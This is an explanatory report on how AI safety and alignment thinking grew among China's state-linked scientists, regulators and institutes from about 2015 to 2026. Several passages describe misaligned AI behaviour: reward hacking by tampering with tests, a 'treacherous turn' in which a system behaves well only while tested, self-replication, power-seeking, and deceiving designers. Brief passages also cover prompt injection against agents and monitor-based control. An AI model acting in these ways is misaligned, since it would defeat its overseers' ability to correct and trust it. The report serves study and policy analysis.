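# The Growth of AI Safety and Alignment Discourse among China's State-Linked Scientists and Research Institutes

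## What does "AI safety" mean in China, and who are the state-linked scientists?

Since about 2020, and much faster since 2023, some of China's most senior computer scientists have come to treat catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a serious matter for research and public policy. Most of them run state-funded laboratories, teach at state universities or sit on official advisory committees. Western researchers had warned for years that future AI systems might become powerful enough to threaten humanity, but for a long time outsiders could not tell whether anyone influential in China agreed. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found "mounting evidence" that they did, with concern growing first among the technical elite and only then starting to reach policymakers. By September 2026 officials were also on record, and a headline that month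 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that promotes and measures safety work, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reported the same month that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American developer Anthropic were warning about.

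### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so translators have to infer the meaning from context. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safety/security" where the context leaves it unclear. Chinese officials use the word for keeping banned political content out of a chatbot's answers, protecting AI software from hackers, and keeping people in control of AI systems, so a ministry that announces an "AI safety" programme may mean any of these.

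AI safety in China was first concerned with political content, and the binding rules still focus on it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's chief online censor and main regulator of data and AI, requires companies to file generative AI models with it before releasing them to the public. In a 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville examined the standards that the CAC released that March. They require developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Colville found a set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, that treats advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power and lists Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining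 national unity". He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and said only that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model named some and also praised the government's own programmes. Most Western testers would call the Zhipu and DeepSeek answers unhelpful, but they are safe by the logic of the sample questions.

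*Anquan* in the sense of protection from hackers became prominent in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf), spread quickly through China. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued an early warning on February 5. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them and leaks the user's data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a topic that drew more than a million views on one social network. Most of these warnings were about people with bad intentions, but CNCERT also listed a different sort of problem that requires no attacker, in which the agent misreads what its user wants.

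The AI Safety Governance Framework, a series of documents from TC260, contains the fullest official discussion of human control over the AI itself. TC260 is the national standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance and writes most Chinese standards on AI safety/security. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines version 2.0 of the framework, which TC260 and CNCERT released in September 2025. That version's appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control. The drafters want humans to keep "the final decision-making authority", and they propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from only preventing risks to keeping technology under human control.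 However, the framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer point out that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change.

The different senses often appear in the same document, and the tests it sets help show how seriously its drafters take each one. In February 2024 TC260 issued technical guidance for the self-assessments that companies must complete before they register a generative AI service. Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on behalf of Concordia AI, that the guidance sorts risks into five main categories and also advises providers to watch for "long-term risks", including deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The drafters set no concrete tests for the long-term risks. TC260 began to turn the guidance into a more authoritative national standard that May, and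 the first draft did not mention long-term risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, from 2025, reports that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards still covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

Evaluation platforms show the same mixture. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes FlagEval, a testing platform from a state-backed laboratory in Beijing. FlagEval's "safety and values" category covers both content "harmful to the national image" and content that could help with a cyberattack.

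Two other common phrases are similarly ambiguous. Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan reads the older uses of this phrase as being about national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though it sounds like a reference to AI escaping human control. And *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either general-purpose AI, which describes today's chatbots, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Counting mentions of "AI safety" in an official text therefore proves very little. The harms its drafters name, and the steps they require developers to take against them, are much better evidence.

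### Alignment, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. For example, a coding model may earn a reward in training whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model learns to tamper with the tests, it earns the reward without doing the task, and its developers cannot tell from the score alone. A human reviewer can catch the tampering in simple programs, but the problem is harder when people can no longer check the model's work.

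Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The term excludes bias, fraud and banned content, even when they do serious damage. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure as an example. It notes that these risks are also called "frontier AI risks" because they often come with the most advanced, or frontier, models.

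Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) ties it to models that depart so far from their authorised limits that a human operator cannot prevent the results. A badly aligned system might cause this, but a model that does exactly as its user asks could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a terrorist group with a pathogen. Framework 2.0 uses the phrase in a different sense when it warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The fear there is that dangerous knowledge will reach the wrong people, not that an AI will escape its operators.

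### The main institutions

"State-linked" covers both institutions and individuals, from an arm of a ministry to a professor with a seat on a committee. All of those below depend on government in some way, but on different parts of it.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit laboratory founded in 2018. According to Elmgren and Guest, it is funded by the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which is responsible for national research policy and issued some of China's first principles on AI ethics. BAAI develops large models and holds one of the country's most prestigious AI conferences. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, is a computer scientist at Peking University. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he was writing about machines that might surpass the human brain as early as 2015. BAAI also has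 semi-official duties. Since October 2023, Huang has represented it as a vice-chair of an expert committee on AI safety/security under the China Cyberspace Security Association. The committee later published the first officially promoted collection of Chinese text for training language models.

Shanghai's city government announced the Shanghai AI Laboratory at the World AI Conference in 2020 and funds it. Elmgren and Guest think the laboratory may also receive national money but could not confirm this. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, which the United States has sanctioned for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Tang died in late 2023. His successor, Zhou Bowen, spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and later led AI work at the online retailer JD.com. The laboratory's stated purpose is to support China's AI industry and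 produce original research. This does not include safety, but the laboratory has become one of the country's most active producers of safety research. Since March 2026 Zhou has also chaired TC260's new working group on AI safety. His deputies come from CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry, a national centre for testing information security and the industry ministry's think tank, so most of them have a background in security in the traditional sense.

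Tsinghua University in Beijing began in 1911 as a school that prepared students for American universities, and it is now a public university under the Ministry of Education. Several of the best-known names in Chinese AI safety work there:

- Andrew Yao is the only Turing Award winner in China (the award is the highest in computer science). He came back from the United States in 2004 and built an undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. In 2024 President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise.
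- Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a centre on international security that has held long-running talks on AI with American think tanks.
- Zhang Bo helped to start AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the risks.

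Tsinghua's address and telephone number are also those of CnAISDA, the network that acts abroad as China's AI safety institute.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is larger and older than any of the AI laboratories. The central government founded it in 1949, funds it, and supervises it through the State Council. It runs research institutes across the sciences and elects academicians, including Yao and Zhang Bo, who work at Tsinghua. Its most prominent voice on AI risk is Zeng Yi, a professor at its Institute of Automation who has briefed the UN Security Council on the subject. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

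The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the closest to government. It is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology and telecommunications industries. CAICT has evaluated AI products since 2018 and manages the AI Industry Alliance, which probably gives it considerable influence over companies. Elmgren and Guest suspect that firms submit their models partly because a good score helps win customers. The tests have covered gender bias, "public order and morality", and whether a model makes "appeals for rights" on its own behalf, which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. In February 2026, CAICT explicitly added loss of control and deception to its benchmark. Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

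### Why professors carry more weight than executives

In the United States, technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, finds that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and that the government fills its advisory bodies with academics instead. This is partly because speaking out is risky. Sheehan recalls that Xi personally decided to cancel the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the government.

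Professors are safer advisers from the party's point of view. University presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and the party has extensive control over staffing and research priorities. Officials also need technical help. When CAC staff first met AI companies to discuss the algorithms they had registered, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives had to use metaphors to explain them.

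Sheehan describes AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. First, something changes, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and party ideology then determine whether it counts as a problem, and of what kind. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies debate solutions in what he calls the "world of ideas", and finally the ministries draft the rules, often with help from outside experts. He traces specific clauses back through these layers. For instance, academics and journalists documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms imposed on food delivery riders, and the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms came to include protections for workers. Companies sometimes influence the rules too, as when Tencent persuaded regulators to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of the more common "deepfakes".

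The scholars have a formal role in the process through advisory committees, which write principles and recommendations but cannot issue binding rules. The most important one for AI risk has been the expert committee on AI governance attached to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, with Zeng Yi as a member. In its 2021 ethical norms, the committee called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Two years later, Xi used nearly the same words in a diplomatic initiative.

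Lecturing at a Politburo study session brings a scholar much closer to power. The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, regularly holds "collective study sessions", at which an outside expert lectures and Xi then gives a speech. Gao Wen led the session on AI in 2018. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, a government-funded institution with close links to the military, and he later co-wrote one of the earliest detailed Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. Press reports give few details of what he told the Politburo, so it is not publicly known whether he raised those dangers. When Sheehan wrote in August 2024, Gao was the only scientist who had led a session on AI. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University led another in April 2025.

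Some observers doubt that the professors' access gives them much influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Framework 2.0, says the government has grown cautious about new rules, while academics continue to debate them with "limited influence on actual policymaking". Executives have also gained some access to leaders. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, received invitations to meet Premier Li Qiang and Xi.

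The scholars also work within limits. According to Logogram, experienced figures generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They have considerable room to say what they think on matters the leadership has not yet decided. In 2023 Sheehan judged that AI governance was one of these. The public debate was "unusually lively and open", in his view, partly because the questions were technical and partly because they were too new for ministries and state companies to have entrenched interests in them.

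## What did Chinese scientists say about AI risk before ChatGPT?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only a few Chinese scientists wrote about AI that might escape human control. Some of them already held senior posts, and they knew the Western literature. They disagreed about whether AGI was near enough to plan for and whether anyone should try to build it. Regulators were mostly working on what algorithms showed people online.

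### Huang Tiejun's "superbrain"

In January 2015 Huang Tiejun, now BAAI's chairman, published an article in *China Reading Weekly* arguing that humans could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. According to Logogram's summary, he saw no fundamental barrier to approximating the brain, either in a physical device built like one or in a simulation. He also argued that such a machine would surpass the human level because its components would be better than biological ones, it could learn from an ever larger stock of data, and it could run continuously and indefinitely. Any number of these machines could work together, and they could improve themselves recursively, with each version designing a better one.

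Huang thought engineers could build intelligence without first understanding it. In a 2017 article he called this approach "imitationalism" and cited the first airplane as an example of its success. But people who copy a brain without understanding it may build a working machine that nobody can explain. In 2021, Huang and his co-authors listed this among the dangers of AGI.

He based his forecast on exponential trends in technology. He expected people to know within ten years, by 2025, whether machines could surpass humans, but Logogram finds that he has consistently expected AGI itself around 2045. That date was at least familiar, since the cover of the Chinese edition of *The Singularity Is Near*, by the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, gave 2045 as the year computers would overtake people.

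Huang's 2015 article was hopeful. He imagined a superbrain less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and a humanity that overcame its physical limits and joined an "even more magnificent" course of evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He closed with a Classical Chinese version of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there that needs to be done.

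Others were more worried that year, including Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who also translated science fiction. He said the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be very fast. He thought that if people were going to lose control, the loss would begin when AI reached human level and be complete by the time superintelligence arrived.

### Should anyone build AGI?

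Many Chinese computer scientists doubted that AGI was a sensible goal. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), which Huang co-wrote, summarised the disagreement. It cited Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who held that the basic methods of existing AI were flawed and that true AI was still very far off. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected autonomous intelligence to take several decades, because the unsolved foundational problems were mathematical.

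In early 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page article on AGI in the China Computer Federation's magazine. Liu and colleagues cite it for the view that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a research direction and, because of various concerns, advised against actively pursuing it. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

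This exchange makes it hard to divide the early figures into cautious and reckless camps. Zhou's advice would have prevented the danger if everyone had followed it, because no one would have built the machine. Huang wanted to build it, but it was Huang who later co-wrote a detailed paper about how it might go wrong. He was interested in the risks because he took the technology seriously, and he never treated them as a reason to give it up.

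Scholars outside computer science also took up the subject. Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, gave a whole issue of his translation newsletter to a long essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* compared Zhao to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to popularise the Western debate. In August 2020, Wang Yanyu, who works on the history of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described the study of AI risk as a field that scholars urgently needed to open up. His *人工智能风险研究* ("AI Risk Research") (Wang, 2020) covered both existing harms and the possible dangers of AGI. He doubted that existing governance could contain the future risks. He argued that ethical constraints and corporate self-regulation were failing, that terrorists might use the technology, and that the idea that innovation should have no forbidden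 zones made it difficult to rule anything out. His call for a new field also suggests that there was little research on AI risk in China at the time.

In May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, several of China's leading AI institutions issued the Beijing AI Principles. They included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined by an industry alliance. Most of the fifteen principles covered familiar ethical topics, such as fairness, privacy, consent and employment. However, "Control Risks" called for developers to keep improving the reliability and controllability of their systems, and "Long-term Planning" encouraged continuing research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The document also warned against a malicious AI race. The principles were voluntary,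 and they set no tests and named no capabilities that developers should avoid.

Andrew Yao started to refer to AI safety in public talks in around 2020, according to Sheehan. His more urgent statements came later.

### The 2021 paper on AGI

The most detailed treatment from this period is the paper by Liu and colleagues, published in June 2021 in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its seven authors, all at Peking University, were Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen. The paper was politically significant mainly because of Gao, who had already lectured to the Politburo on AI. Sheehan points out that its arguments were not especially novel.

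The academy funded the work through a consulting project on a development strategy for AI that would be *anquan* (safe/secure) and *zizhu kekong* (independent and controllable). Chinese officials normally use the second phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, so this paper about machines that might betray humanity came out of a project that was also about national self-reliance. According to the paper, China was behind on the subject, and its researchers and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to the value of AGI safety/security.

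#### Three sources of risk

Liu and colleagues traced the danger to three sources, one of which they called "model uninterpretability". Unless people can explain how a system reaches its results, they cannot confirm that it is pursuing the objective it was given. Their example was a diagnostic system whose accuracy doctors can estimate statistically without knowing which factors it considered.

Another source of risk was unreliable algorithms and hardware. The examples did not involve AGI. A European rocket failed because its software produced a number with more digits than the hardware could hold, and an incorrect assumption in trading software contributed to a Wall Street flash crash.

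The authors called the remaining source the "uncontrollability of consciousness", meaning that an AGI might develop its own aims and rewrite the rules of its own development. Logogram notes that the three sources roughly match an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance (understanding and monitoring a system), robustness (making it work reliably in unexpected conditions) and specification (giving it the right goal). The match is loosest for consciousness, since being conscious is different from having the wrong goal.

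#### The intelligence explosion

The central argument is spread over several parts of the paper. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. People design the first version of an AGI and can control it well.
2. The system becomes able to design intelligence without help. The authors borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks are a landscape, their height is their difficulty for a computer, and the sea level marks what computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water covers the task of designing AI.
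3. Machines then replace people in AI research. Every improvement makes the next one faster, and the system comes to surpass human understanding by a long way.
4. At that stage people can no longer tell whether it will go on obeying them. The authors take the term "treacherous turn" from Bostrom for the moment when a system that cooperated while it was weak stops cooperating.
5. Early testing does not solve the problem. The authors compare people and AGI to a principal and an agent, like an owner and a hired manager, except that this agent can work out its own strategy and behave differently later. Good behaviour in the laboratory is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards.
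6. If an intelligence explosion happens, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Humanity should therefore design a controlled explosion, with the right initial conditions, and keep the consequences within an acceptable range.

The fifth step is the best part of the paper. It recognizes that a system may behave well because its developers are testing it, a problem that researchers later studied in real models. The last step is the weakest. Liu and colleagues write earlier in the paper that it "remains unknown" whether an AGI's decisions would harm human interests, and they never explain why the result would be "inevitably catastrophic". Bostrom fills this gap by arguing that almost any goal would give a powerful system reasons to acquire resources and resist interference. Liu and colleagues cite his book repeatedly but leave out that argument, so they give skeptical readers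 little reason to accept their conclusion.

#### The proposed defences

For the research stage, Liu and colleagues proposed three strategies.

They wanted better theory so that people could understand how models work. This included mathematical study of deep learning, designs based on neuroscience, and meta-learning, in which a system learns from earlier tasks how to learn new ones.

They also wanted strict control over an AGI's underlying values. They described a "value network" that guides an "action network". They thought it extremely difficult to limit what happens inside the value network, so they suggested checking each action against explicit rules added to the action network. Separate monitoring software would watch the system's behaviour over time, and an outside mechanism would interrupt it if the behaviour drifted from acceptable values. Logogram compares this to what Western researchers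 now call AI control, which means designing safeguards that still work if the model is untrustworthy. The idea is sensible, but a system that plans ahead could do damage through a series of actions that each look harmless. The paper acknowledges in a later section that writing detailed rules for highly diverse situations, and getting them right the first time, seems impossible.

The remaining strategy was to standardise model designs, training methods, datasets and security guarantees. Much of this is ordinary engineering policy. Common model components, for example, would make software easier to move between machines and to speed up with specialised chips. Only the proposal on security guarantees deals directly with dangerous AGI, and it contains little beyond a call for clear, executable standards.

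For the application stage, the paper draws on Bostrom's four ways of choosing a machine's motives in advance. Developers could specify the rules or goals directly, or give the system modest ambitions that limit its behaviour. They could also start from an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or define a process by which the system works out the right standards for itself. The paper illustrates the difficulty of direct specification with an AI told to make people smile, which might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The same section also discusses deepfakes, faulty autopilots and malicious third-party software, and recommends international cooperation and more training for Chinese specialists.

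#### Where the paper is confused

Logogram calls the paper "rather meandering" and objects in particular to its use of "consciousness". The paper warns that consciousness is what makes an AGI slip out of human control, but it also recommends meta-learning as a defence, partly because this will help AGI to "develop consciousness similar to that of human beings". Logogram suggests that this apparent contradiction arises because the paper uses the word for two different ideas. One is the mental structure that lets people learn quickly from few examples, and the other is closer to scheming, in which a system understands its situation and works against its operators.

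A system could deceive its developers without being conscious in any ordinary sense, so a regulator who waited for signs of consciousness might look for the wrong thing. The recommendation to use meta-learning also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that AGI should serve people passively "rather than learning on its own initiative". It is hard to see how a system built to learn how to learn could be passive in this way. Logogram also doubts that meta-learning would make models easier to interpret, since a general learning mechanism might be more abstract than a collection of narrow ones, and so harder to understand.

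*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* calls evolutionary algorithms a "feasible route" for giving an AGI human values. A program would generate rules at random, score them with an evaluation function, and keep the ones that scored well. Reinforcement learning would then let the system accumulate values as it worked. But as Logogram points out, the paper does not explain where the scores would come from. That is the hard part, because an evaluation function that could recognise human values would already need a specification of them. The next paragraph instead argues that human values took millions of years to evolve and that reproducing the process would be extremely difficult, so the only way to do it is to emulate an entire human brain. Its source for this claim is Huang's own 2015 "superbrain" article.

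Logogram concludes that the passage does not feel like a serious attempt to propose research directions. That seems fair, and it applies to much of the paper. The paper is still valuable as evidence that in 2021 a Politburo lecturer and the future chairman of BAAI were willing to write, in Chinese and in an official academy's journal, that uncontrolled AGI would be a catastrophe. They had read Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by American researchers, but had not yet turned this reading into a research programme.

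### Zhang Bo and the loss of control over crude systems

Zhang Bo, by contrast, was concerned with the weaknesses of existing systems, which he often explained by dividing the history of AI into three generations. The first was expert systems, which applied rules written by people and were rigid and limited. The second learns from data and includes the neural networks behind modern AI. These systems are far more capable, but in Zhang's view they lack robustness, controllability and explainability. He wanted a third generation that would combine the strengths of the first two by drawing on knowledge as well as data, algorithms and computing power.

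At the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, Zhang said "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". People had assumed, he said, that they would lose control of robots only when the machines approached or surpassed human intelligence. He meant that people could not reliably predict or govern what neural networks do, not that machines resisted being switched off. That claim is weaker than the one in the 2021 paper and much easier to support. He called the problem "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern".

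He was accordingly concerned with near-term dangers such as algorithmic bias and deepfakes, and he already considered deepfake fraud a significant risk. At that time he dismissed the possibility that people would misuse AI to create weapons. He distinguished deliberate misuse (*lanyong*), which he thought required legal constraints and public scrutiny, from accidents (*wuyong*), for which he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through use, and remedial measures prepared in advance.

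A ministry could act on most of this immediately, unlike the proposals for AGI. But Zhang did not think engineering could remove the problem completely. He has often described a tension between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent and so cannot be completely obedient. Gao and Huang feared a system too capable to control, while Zhang thought some control was lost as soon as a machine became useful.

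### The 2021 Ethical Norms and the first AI regulations

In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, led by Xue Lan, issued its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of its six basic norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI safety were entering policy discussions.

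It was no more than a hint. The same norm gives people the right to accept or refuse a service that uses AI, to stop interacting with it, and to halt the system at any time. Those rights would protect a customer of an automated bank as much as they would protect humanity from a superintelligence. The clause does not mention recursive self-improvement or deception, or explain how to halt a system that resisted. Sheehan also stresses that the norms were "soft law" from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the party leadership's views.

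The binding rules of the period dealt instead with AI's role in creating and spreading content online. The CAC issued China's first two regulations aimed specifically at AI. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. The CAC completed the second, on deepfakes, that November, days before ChatGPT appeared. The two regulations introduced tools that regulators would use again, including a requirement for providers to carry out "safety/security evaluations" of their algorithms.

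That requirement resembles what Zhang had asked for, but Sheehan explains that the evaluations were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. A company could satisfy them by showing that its algorithm would not promote a banned topic or mistreat its users. Neither regulation required a developer to check whether a model could deceive its testers or help design its successor.

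## What made AI safety a prominent subject in 2023 and 2024?

Matt Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that two years earlier people in China sometimes raised AI safety in private, but it was not part of mainstream policy discussion and was only a small part of mainstream technical discussion. Most of the change in the debate came between spring 2023 and summer 2024.

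### ChatGPT and two open letters

The CAC had only just finished its rules on deepfakes when ChatGPT came out, and within months it had drafted a new regulation on generative AI. Like the earlier rules, the draft dealt mainly with what the public would read, and it had little to do with catastrophic risk. Officials who worried about growth and competition with the United States then persuaded the CAC to soften it.

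The chatbot made an old argument easier for scientists to take seriously. When Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun wrote about AGI in 2021, they were describing a hypothetical machine. By early 2023, their colleagues could use a program that wrote essays and computer code, and ask what its successors might do. Sheehan finds that Chinese technical and policy discussions of AI safety grew quickly in the first half of that year.

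In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligence. At first, the pause would have stopped American laboratories and had little effect on China, because no Chinese laboratory could yet match GPT-4.

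In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng, who had also signed the pause letter, signed the statement, as did Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who ran Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The statement contained no specific demands, which made it easier to sign than the pause letter, but it described the danger in much stronger terms than any Chinese official document had. Zeng was still on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance in 2025, so signing does not seem to have harmed him.

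### BAAI's forum in June 2023

In June 2023 BAAI devoted a full day to the safety and alignment of large frontier models, and some of China's most prominent computer scientists discussed the subject with Western colleagues. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke by video. Hinton had left Google the month before and was warning about the technology he had helped to create.

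BAAI's role as host mattered more than any of the talks. Anyone could sign a foreign letter as a private person, but BAAI was a state-funded laboratory building large models itself, so its leaders were hard to dismiss as outsiders who disliked the technology. In the same months, Zhang Ya-Qin, Andrew Yao and BAAI's dean all spoke publicly about AI safety, and Yao's remarks became more frequent and urgent.

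BAAI could also bring AI safety to the attention of senior politicians, though only briefly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that the public materials from Premier Li Qiang's visit in early 2024 showed one short reference to AI safety, on a presentation slide. It found little focus on safety in leaders' visits to laboratories that spring.

### The paper on extreme risks

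In October 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, published "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" with many co-authors, including Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. *Science* published the paper the following May as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress".

The paper warned that unchecked progress could end in large-scale loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, through either large-scale misuse or "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". It listed the technical research that safety would require and asked major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on it.

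Yao's name gave the paper scientific weight in China. Xue's name was more useful politically because he chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms. He had now put his name to a paper that described specifically how people might lose control of AI, which the norms had not done.

Spending in China was far below a third. That December the National Natural Science Foundation, a government funder, invited applications for what Concordia AI identified as the foundation's first projects on value alignment. The call offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000) in total, and only two of its six research directions concerned safety.

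### Ditchley Park and Bletchley Park

Also in October, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on a joint statement. Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, signed the first statement alongside Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre CHAI, contains the text.

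The signatories believed that AI might pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to require the registration of models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and make frontier developers accept independent audits. Registration would also cover open-source copies and derivatives, which would be very hard to enforce because a government cannot easily find everyone who has downloaded a model. The signatories wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down at once, along with all its copies, but they did not say what the lines should be. They repeated the call for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and asked government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion.

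Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative the same month. The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists human control among the things developers should ensure, along with explainability and accurate data. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Xi thus endorsed both human control of AI and objections plainly aimed at the United States.

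Britain then invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, despite considerable controversy. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher. In the opening session he spoke about keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a larger voice. China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other parties in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

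The declaration was the first statement on frontier AI risk that China had joined with the United States and its allies, but it placed no new requirements on anyone. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, so they had a good reason to sign whether or not they were worried about the risks. Their later conduct fits either explanation. In a speech on AI governance in Beijing the following March, Wu cited Xi's initiative and a United Nations resolution but apparently not the declaration. In May, however, China and France referred to it favourably in a joint statement during Xi's visit to Paris.

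### The Beijing red lines

The second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as a partner. The signatories this time included Hinton, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. They wrote the list that the first meeting had left blank. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five:

1. No AI system should be able to make copies of itself or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too. A laboratory could still use AI to design its next model under those conditions.
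2. No AI system should take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence.
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross one of the other lines.

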